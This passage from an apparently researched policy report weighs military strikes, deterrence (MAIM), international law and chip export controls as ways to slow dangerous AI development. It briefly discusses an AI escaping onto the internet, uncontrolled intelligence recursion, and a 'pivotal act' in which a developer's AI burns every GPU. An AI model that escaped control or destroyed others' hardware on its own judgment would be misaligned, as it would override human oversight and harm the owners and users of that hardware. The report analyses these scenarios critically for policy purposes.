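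In some ways, the calculation makes recovery look easier than it would be for the defender. The surviving chips would be of several makes and spread across many buildings, and many would be doing work that other companies and the armed forces wanted to continue. Moving them to one developer within a month would be very hard. They would be more useful for thousands of separate experiments than for one big training run. There is also less to gain from pooling if a country has already done it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its developers can nearly match the Americans. An attack on China might therefore cause a longer delay than the pooling result suggests.

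The strike model's largest assumption is that the defending government will pay whatever it takes to keep building on schedule. Private investors and insurers would probably be more cautious about data centres that had just been bombed, and the public might decide that AI wasn't worth a war. A private company without state support would be much worse off, because it couldn't commandeer anyone else's chips and might go bankrupt before it could replace its own. The short delays in the model therefore apply to a developer backed by a major power.

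The three-year ceiling also depends on AI speeding up AI research enough for better methods to make up for missing chips. If that effect were weak, the developer would need to replace more of its lost compute, and the delay would be longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. Destroying 90% of a country's compute is a tenfold cut, so it would set the country back by about that long if it never replaced the chips, and by less if new chips arrived within a couple of years. This is close to the strike model's estimate, given how rough both are.

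China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, and its armed forces would be less able to reach them. China also gets so much of its compute from Nvidia chips that damaging the American supply chain would damage its own.

Even if an attack succeeded, safety researchers might not be able to make good use of the delay. The modeller expects the victim to move its AI work into protected sites under military control and to concentrate on abilities that would defeat the next attack. Safety researchers would have a year or two more, but they might spend it inside a secret weapons programme, unable to exchange findings with anyone abroad.

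### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Military attacks on data centres have already happened. Early on 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the sites. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, considers the strikes a deliberate attempt to frighten investors. They were the first military action to disrupt the services of a major American technology company.

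The drones may have damaged surprisingly few computers directly. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, citing an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider, reports that 14 racks were out of action and five more were affected at one of the UAE sites. But the building also had structural damage, the cooling had failed, and water from the fire-suppression system had got in. More attacks followed while engineers were trying to make repairs, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy equipment slower and more expensive to bring in.

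At the end of April Amazon expected the repairs to take several more months. That month a second part of its Bahrain operation failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September the company gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE, with no completion date, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

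So a few drones put sites out of use for more than six months, but most customers had moved elsewhere before Amazon declared their data lost. Careem, which runs an app used across the region, moved its services overnight and was fully running again the next day. An AI developer that rented a modest number of chips could probably move too, but one that had 300,000 chips in a single building couldn't, because nobody keeps that many spare.

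Air defences also failed to protect the data centres, although they stopped most of what Iran fired. By Soliman's count, Iran had launched 5,208 drones by 6 May, and 253 of them, about one in 20, got through. That interception rate is impressive for a city, but it may be too low to protect a building full of delicate, expensive machines.

The strikes had little effect on the Gulf's AI plans. Work continued on more than $100 billion of projects, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), although insurance costs rose sharply. Soliman attributes this to Gulf governments, which provide much of the money and regard AI as essential to their economies after oil. This supports the strike model's assumption that the defender is determined, at least where the state is paying. American companies have been quieter, and one consultant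 who works in the region now recommends waiting to see what happens.

The defenders are adapting too. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is also considering putting data centres underground. Either change would make a second attack harder. Iran has continued to make threats. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran.

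### Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

Governments have more experience of attacking nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. Supporters of the raid believe it kept Saddam Hussein from getting plutonium for a bomb. Critics, notably the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argue that the reactor was badly suited to producing plutonium for a bomb and that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. When the Gulf War interrupted that programme in 1991, many experts thought Iraq was within a few years of a weapon.

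Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service, then replaced them within months. Some American officials believed that cyberattacks and other measures had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka later disputed that the delay was large, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet also spread beyond Natanz and infected around 100,000 computers, though it did little harm to most of them.

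In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A preliminary American intelligence report, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, although President Trump had declared the sites "obliterated". The Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Afterwards it suspended its cooperation with the agency, so inspectors couldn't establish what had happened to the material. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again eight months after the first strikes.

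Nobody can observe what Iraq or Iran would have done without the attacks, so these disputes may never end. Estimates of the delay from the 2025 strikes ranged from "months" to "years", which also shows how little an attacker may know about its own success, even with satellites and agents. A government that attacked an AI developer would face the same uncertainty. It might know that it had destroyed a building, but not how many chips the developer had elsewhere or how much the developer could still do with them.

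A developer should usually be able to replace its equipment more easily than Iran did. Iran had to make its own centrifuges under sanctions, but AI chips are commercial products made by the million, which a developer can buy or rent unless someone controls the supply. The strike on the Osirak reactor caused the most certain delay to one route to a bomb because France, the only likely supplier of a replacement, didn't provide one.

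### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If an attack would be so risky, perhaps the threat of one could do the job. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this case in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

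1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and perhaps even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to, so they would rather sabotage its project than let it succeed.
3. They are able to, because the most advanced AI depends on huge, visible data centres and on companies with weak security.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate.

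Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They think it could turn one country's small lead into a decisive one, or cause that country to lose control of its AI. They propose that states start with mild interventions and escalate gradually, tell each other what they consider unacceptable, and accept inspections. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests using the ability to sabotage as leverage to get those inspections.

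The risk depends heavily on whether a state can tell what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, and cites the surprise in Washington when China's DeepSeek produced a strong model with modest resources. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and order sabotage by mistake, or they might miss a new method that was about to put China ahead. If both sides fear missing a breakthrough, each has a reason to strike first. Spying to prevent such mistakes could also cause a crisis, especially since the same spies could steal the technology.

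Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous but blame the AI race rather than their proposal. They argue that states will spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, and that agreed inspections would make mistakes less likely. They also expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice. These arguments are a fair defence of inspections but a weaker one of threatening sabotage, because a government with a sabotage plan ready can act on a false alarm much faster than one without.

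Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that threats of sabotage are also less credible than threats of nuclear retaliation. AI improves in small steps, none of which justifies an attack as obviously as a nuclear strike would. Sabotage is also more likely to fail than nuclear retaliation, which would almost certainly be devastating. The attacker may even have more to fear than the target. The first Trump administration reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might rather risk American dominance than risk carrying out its threat. It might also think it could steal the model and catch up.

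Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. No country has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly what response that would provoke. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a rival sabotages the project before it succeeds. They liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than to the nuclear stand-off with Russia.

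The comparison with Iran isn't entirely reassuring, since years of sabotage didn't resolve the dispute and bombing followed. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a stronger objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses its AI programme if it gives in to the threat and can lose no more than that by defying it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would reveal its intentions. They also hope that threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones.

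If the strike model is right, the RAND objection is stronger than it first looks. Sabotage would delay a determined state by a few years at most, and the state would lose more by stopping for good. The threat of a wider war might deter it more than sabotage would, but that prospect also deters the attacker.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of escalation in the longer term, because cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working as AI projects improve their security, leaving missiles as the only threat. MAIM's supporters would like states to avoid this by building data centres far from cities and keeping their projects somewhat vulnerable, which would expose their most valuable technology to attack by their main rival. Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite policy, in which the United States protects its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation. They consider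 it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would take action serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters predict. The figures are personal judgements, and they aren't fully independent because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight.

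The two sides disagree less about how long deterrence could last. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that deterrence would slow AI down rather than stop it, because better methods will eventually make the big data centres unnecessary.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials play through a scenario to work out when and how they could keep China from building AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It also warns that the arrival of such AI may be neither sudden nor observable, in which case it would be hard to know when to intervene.

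### What international law allows

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. Under the traditional test, the need for self-defence must be so urgent that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. The test comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*.

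Preventive force, used against a more distant danger, has far less support. In 2002 the US government argued for a looser definition of imminence for terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, but few other governments adopted it. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state with a good case for preventive action should take that case to the Security Council. In 1981 the Council, including the United States, had unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor.

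Training an AI model isn't an armed attack, and a government would struggle to show that one was imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that norms will change as officials understand the danger. They may be right about the future, but current law doesn't treat such a bid as an act of war. The Security Council offers little help against the most likely targets, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

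The Charter also prohibits threats. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is threatening it. This is a problem for MAIM, because an explicit warning of missile strikes could break the law before anyone fired. The law on cyberattacks is less clear. Many states would treat a cyberattack as a use of force if it did the kind of damage that a bomb does. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was serious enough to justify self-defence.

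Once a war has begun, an attacker may lawfully strike a data centre if it makes an effective contribution to military action, destroying it brings a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Soliman points out that data centres are often hard to classify as military or civilian, because the same building may serve banks, hospitals and an army. An attack on a site that only trained a commercial model would be harder to justify, however dangerous its owner's rivals thought the model was.

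A state can avoid most of these problems if the government of the country where the chips are located agrees to act. A friendly government could use an ordinary police raid against a hidden group, for example.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Some AI researchers have imagined a developer, rather than a government, destroying compute. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that the first group to build a very powerful AI and keep it under control would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His standard example was to burn all GPUs, the type of chip that includes Nvidia's H100. He said that he didn't recommend this and had chosen it to convey roughly how powerful the AI would need to be.

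Taken literally, the plan is for an AI to burn every AI chip in the world. If the factories then carried on as planned, the world would have as much AI compute as before in about nine months. To cause a longer delay, the AI would also have to stop the factories, or keep burning chips for as long as the danger lasted. Its owners would then be deciding indefinitely who could have a computer powerful enough for AI.

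Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued the same year that developers shouldn't plan such acts. A company that intended to destroy its competitors' property would struggle to cooperate with anyone, and its staff would have reason to distrust each other. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their safety, race harder and take more risks. The company would also feel pressure to use its AI before being sure it could control it.

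Critch also thinks the argument for such plans is incomplete, because even if one careful developer can't make the world safe while careless ones carry on, it doesn't follow that the careful one has to stop them by force. Before it had an AI capable of stopping them, it would probably have something impressive enough to convince governments that the danger was real. Governments could then regulate every developer, with far more legitimacy than a single developer would have.

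He objects to AI developers controlling the destructive capability, not to the capability itself. He would like humanity to have ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet or a country developing one recklessly. The obvious weakness in his position is that governments might not be convinced in time, or might be convinced and start a race of their own. But if a developer acted alone, everyone else would have to trust that it had judged both its rivals and its own AI correctly.

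In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike, even if it belonged to a country outside the agreement. Under current law, such a strike would need approval from the Security Council or the target country, and a country that had refused to join the agreement would be unlikely to consent.

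## What does control of the chip supply chain reach, and what does it miss?

A government can keep chips from a dangerous developer without bombing the factory that makes them. It can forbid the factory from taking the developer's orders, or forbid other companies from selling the factory the machines and memory it needs. These controls are possible because an AI chip passes through several countries on its way to a data centre, and at some steps only a few companies can do the work.

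### From design to server

A chip starts as a design, which engineers at a company such as Nvidia draw up with specialised software. A factory, called a fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints the pattern for each layer with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the most precise of them, called immersion machines, focus it through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. They print finer patterns in fewer steps, which leaves less room for error, according to Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

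The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that exchanges data with it very quickly. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory, and a server maker installs the result in a server for a data centre.

| Step | Leading companies | Governments with legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with more than half of the AI compute sold | United States |
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | Netherlands; United States through American parts |
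| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | Taiwan; United States through American machines and software |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (50% of revenue), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | South Korea; United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, and specialists such as ASE and Amkor | Taiwan; United States |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan; United States |

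The memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. They add up to 101% because of rounding.

The United States appears in every row because it claims authority over some foreign-made goods. Its "foreign direct product" rules cover certain items made abroad with American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, so the US government can require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in China. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this authority worldwide.

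### Machines, servicing and memory

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted a much wider range of chipmaking machines. A few kinds need a licence for any Chinese buyer, but the limits on most others apply only to fabs that are on the Entity List or make advanced chips.

This gave Chinese companies an obvious way round the controls. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two neighbouring buildings that belong to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. One was on the Entity List, but the other could import most machines because SMIC said it made older kinds of chip. An overhead track carried wafers between them. American toolmakers could also legally supply restricted fabs from their factories in Malaysia, as long as no American took part. Patel and colleagues estimated that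 a network of fabs controlled by Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign machines in 2024, more than half of it with American companies. They concluded that officials should treat all Chinese fabs as one customer, because nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed some gaps in December 2024. It added eight categories to its control list and revised eight more, covering machines, software and high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. The memory controls cover South Korean products too. Chinese chipmakers now look for high-bandwidth memory through unofficial channels, where it can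 cost several times the normal price.

Unlike most supply-chain controls, restrictions on servicing affect machines that a fab already has, because chipmaking machines need spare parts, software updates and regular visits from engineers. The United States forbids Americans to service restricted equipment, but Dutch and Japanese engineers can still help fabs that their own governments haven't restricted. In 2024 Patel and colleagues thought that China's existing advanced fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, and might not be able to operate at all, if the United States claimed authority over every machine with any American content and withheld both sales and service. Nobody has tried this, and the fabs have had two years' warning to stockpile parts and train their own technicians.

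### Who may order an advanced chip

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know who its real customer is. Huawei took advantage of this by ordering processors from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese design company. The think tank CSIS later estimated that it got more than two million of them. BIS responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which works roughly as follows:

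1. A foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip made with 16-nanometre technology or better is a restricted data-centre processor.
2. If BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer is temporarily "authorised", the designer can certify that the chip is too weak to need a licence.
3. If not, certain foundries and packaging companies could certify that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

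The November 2026 rule removes the third route for many designers. It applies to companies that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country of concern, or one of the five countries with a new licence requirement, including Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries must therefore check both a customer's location and its ownership. The rule also requires a licence to send a restricted chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have set up a design firm in Singapore and had TSMC ship the chips to a third country.

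Authorised status is temporary, for designers from Taiwan and close American allies while they apply for approval. Those that apply after the 31 December 2026 deadline stay authorised for only 180 days, according to the Federal Register. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* adds that authorised designers face extra checks and quarterly reporting. Israeli designers can't be authorised, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that BIS hasn't already approved.

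TSMC reacted within days. It will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless Chinese customers get American licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Most Chinese designers will have to use 28- or 40-nanometre technology, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. They could go to SMIC instead, but it is short of capacity.

### What China can make for itself

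Huawei hoped to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei rates the 950PR at about half the H100's 8-bit speed, so the target is roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will gain more than 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei's target is a little over 1% of that.

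Manufacturing bottlenecks, not weak demand, hold Huawei back. In September 2026 it brought its next training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, but admitted that supply couldn't keep up with orders (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

SMIC makes the 950PR with a 7-nanometre-class process and no EUV machines, so it has to expose some layers several times with DUV light. Each extra step adds a chance of ruining the chip. The company plans to increase its most advanced production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It wants to reach half a million by 2030.

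Yield, the share of chips that work, matters as much as the number of wafers. Estimates for Huawei's AI processors in 2025 ranged from 5% to 20%, while Nvidia's probably achieved 60–80%. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100's. If each 950PR needs two of that size, 750,000 chips would take around 10,000 wafers a month at a 20% yield but more than 40,000 at 5%. SMIC couldn't meet Huawei's target at a 5% yield. It probably could at 20%, but that would use half of its original capacity, which Huawei also needs for phones.

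Memory may be an even tighter limit. CXMT, China's largest maker of conventional memory, planned in October 2026 to start limited production of HBM3E, the kind that earns foreign suppliers most of their HBM revenue. Only 20–30% of its chips worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and one person familiar with the tests told Reuters that they performed more like the previous generation. Starting production with such poor results suggests a severe memory shortage. Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers have raised their prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. Huawei has also designed its own memory for the 950PR.

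China has made more progress in lithography than many outsiders expected. It has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use (Li (2026), *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, its main lithography company, says more than 90% of the key components in its chip-printing machines are Chinese (DIGITIMES (2026), *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*). The share of Chinese components doesn't show how well the machines work. A fab needs them to print accurately at high speed, day after day. The company had announced an immersion machine in 2023, but there was no sign that a chipmaker had adopted it.

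Chinese EUV machines are further off. In autumn 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source but didn't switch it on. It claimed an output of 15 watts, while ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports that Langdao also seems to have measured its output at a point that gives a higher figure. A separate, secret project in Shenzhen is probably more advanced. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers there had built a complete EUV prototype, which produced light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

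### Do the controls slow China down or spur it on?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which favours tighter controls, thinks existing controls have held Chinese chip production far below demand. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processors in 2025, or about 170 to 180 times after accounting for China's low yields. IFP also projected that the United States would have a 70-fold lead in high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and that China would make enough of it for only 275,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips.

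IFP also doubted that China had yet made Huawei's AI chips in volume. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened. City News Service's more recent *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei has installed over 1,000 "super-nodes" of linked 910C chips. If each has 384 chips, like the system IFP describes, that is over 384,000 chips. Many of them may contain foreign parts that Huawei can't replace.

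The other reading is that the controls have given Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to help one another. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia. Once developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they have less reason to go back to Nvidia's. ASML's finance chief has similarly warned that the MATCH Act, an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, would push China to build its own.

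It's hard to say how much of this effort the controls caused. China announced its plan to become a leader in semiconductors in 2015, years before the main restrictions. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese toolmakers to gain market share whatever the West did, because the state subsidises them and presses fabs to buy their products. They also noted that Chinese fabs put domestic machines next to Western ones and used data from the Western machines to improve them, so continued sales can speed up self-sufficiency too. China's own restrictions on Nvidia imports have also protected Huawei from competition at times when American policy would have allowed the sales.

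The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest, because they concern different periods. The controls are clearly reducing China's output now. If they also lead China to make everything itself sooner, they will later stop working for good, because a government can't withhold parts that China no longer needs from it. An analyst at the bank UBS put Chinese lithography at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004 (Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). ASML then took about 15 years to get EUV into commercial production. China could be quicker, since it knows the method works and employs people who have done it before. A government that mainly fears the next three or four years should therefore give more weight to the lost production, while one that still wants to be able to restrict China's supply in the late 2030s has more reason to worry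 about Chinese self-sufficiency.

### Chips that are already installed

Even effective supply chain controls don't affect chips that a developer already has. Those chips need electricity, cooling and occasional repairs, but nothing more from Nvidia or TSMC. A developer cut off from new chips would therefore lose computing power only as its existing ones broke down.

The best public evidence on breakdowns comes from Meta, which in 2024 described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the work 220 times. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have a fault each year. Permanent losses should be lower, because some faulty chips work again after a reset, but these chips were fairly new and failures usually become more common with age. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, mostly because they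 expect newer chips to make the old ones uneconomic by then. An owner who couldn't buy newer chips would keep the old ones running. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, is still available to rent.

The table shows how much of a stock of chips would survive at three constant rates of loss. The highest rate is a deliberately pessimistic assumption for chips that run hot and are poorly maintained.

| Share lost each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to lose half |
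|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% | 23 years |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% | 7 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 3 years |

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it received no new chips after that and lost 9% of its compute a year, it would still have about 1.1 million at the end of 2030. That is enough to perform 10^26 operations, the Biden administration's former reporting threshold, in under three days. A supply cut would put the company far behind competitors whose compute kept growing, but it could still train large models.

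The developer could also gain access to chips that other people already have. OpenAI's 1.74 million chips were about a tenth of those running worldwide, so a company with enough money could expand several times over without any newly made chips. It could outbid other tenants for rented capacity, buy second-hand chips or take over a competitor. It could also obtain smuggled chips. A supply cut aimed at one developer therefore needs rental controls too. Stopping production for everyone would keep the world's total from growing, but it would also make existing chips more valuable and give their owners more reason to look after them.

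### Retaliation, allies and ordinary users

China can restrict supplies too. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the powerful magnets that cars, weapons and chipmaking machines need. On 3 December 2024, the day after the new American controls on memory and chipmaking machines, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, mainly in response to tariffs, it began to require export licences for several rare earths, and the resulting magnet shortages interrupted production at some car factories.

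China's rare-earth controls have made the United States back down. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, where American suppliers dominate the market. It lifted the restriction about six weeks later, after China agreed to allow more rare-earth exports. In October China responded to the latest extension of the American blacklist with much wider rare-earth controls, which also covered foreign products containing traces of Chinese material. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials extended it. A developer that China protects can therefore expect the two governments to negotiate over some of the restrictions on it.

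Allies don't always agree about which Chinese companies to restrict. In 2024 Japan and the Netherlands broadly matched the American limits that applied to all of China, but not the stricter ones on particular fabs. If only the United States bans a machine, a foreign competitor may make the sale. Patel and colleagues give the example of a type of etching machine that only America's Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron could make. The United States could claim authority over the Japanese machine because it contains American technology, but that would do serious diplomatic damage.

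The November 2026 rule relies more on threats. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting when a country tolerates evasion. Friendly companies, including South Korean packaging firms and Samsung's foundry, may also lose business because the rule sharply narrows a fast track that they used for foreign designers' chips, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

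Equipment makers have coped with the controls better than two members of Congress from California predicted in 2024, when they warned the Commerce Department that some companies risked a "death spiral". The first two years of controls were among the best in the industry's history, and Lam recovered within a year from losing what may have been its largest customer. Some of the revenue came from Chinese fabs buying early because they expected tighter rules, so these results don't prove that a complete ban would be harmless to equipment makers.

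The foundry rule could also affect people who have never used an AI chip. The 16-nanometre technology that triggers it is about ten years old, and manufacturers use it for phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* says that TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese and other customers while it checked compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC hasn't confirmed this, and nobody has published how many shipments were held or for how long. Most of these chips should eventually pass, since they are far too weak to need a licence, but a small design firm may not be able to wait.

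### Dismantling the industry by agreement

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed that governments go much further and "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He rejects the idea that the world has to choose between constant surveillance of AI users and letting terrorists have dangerous AI. If the hardware no longer existed, governments would have much less to watch.

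Krueger would start with an international agreement, probably between the United States and China, with ways for each country to check on the others. Governments would shut down the main fabs and their key suppliers and compensate the companies through buyouts. They would also buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at well above the market price. To stop anyone from rebuilding the industry in secret, they might have to monitor its former workers. He thinks this monitoring would fall far short of mass surveillance.

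This is more practical than it sounds because most of the companies that would have to close are in just four countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. TSMC's staff hold its knowledge collectively, so a spy or a single defector couldn't easily recreate it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two leaders of MIRI, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. The same page sketches a milder plan, in which governments would stop the production of AI chips, let fabs keep making other chips under supervision and have inspectors monitor existing AI chips.

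Political will is the most obvious obstacle, and Krueger himself calls it the main sticking point. The United States has the largest lead in AI and would give up the most. The buyouts would also be very expensive. At $30,000 each, the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion. Newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power, but the stock has more than doubled since then. Nvidia's shares alone were worth over $4 trillion at the end of 2025.

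The fabs that make AI processors also make the main chips for new phones and computers. Without them, production would have to move to older factories that are already busy with other work, and scientists would lose hardware they use for weather forecasting and physics. Krueger underestimates this disruption in arguing that consumers would lose little apart from AI because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. The milder plan avoids much of this harm, but it leaves the fabs standing, so a government that changed its mind could restart AI chip production far sooner.

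Closing TSMC and ASML might not be enough, because SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class AI processors without EUV machines. The agreement would also have to cover DUV machines and older fabs, and restricting each older generation of technology would affect more ordinary products. Krueger accepts that governments might need broader restrictions and that they would miss some chips. He also accepts that the plan gets weaker with every year of delay, as more chips spread and better methods make small numbers of them more dangerous.

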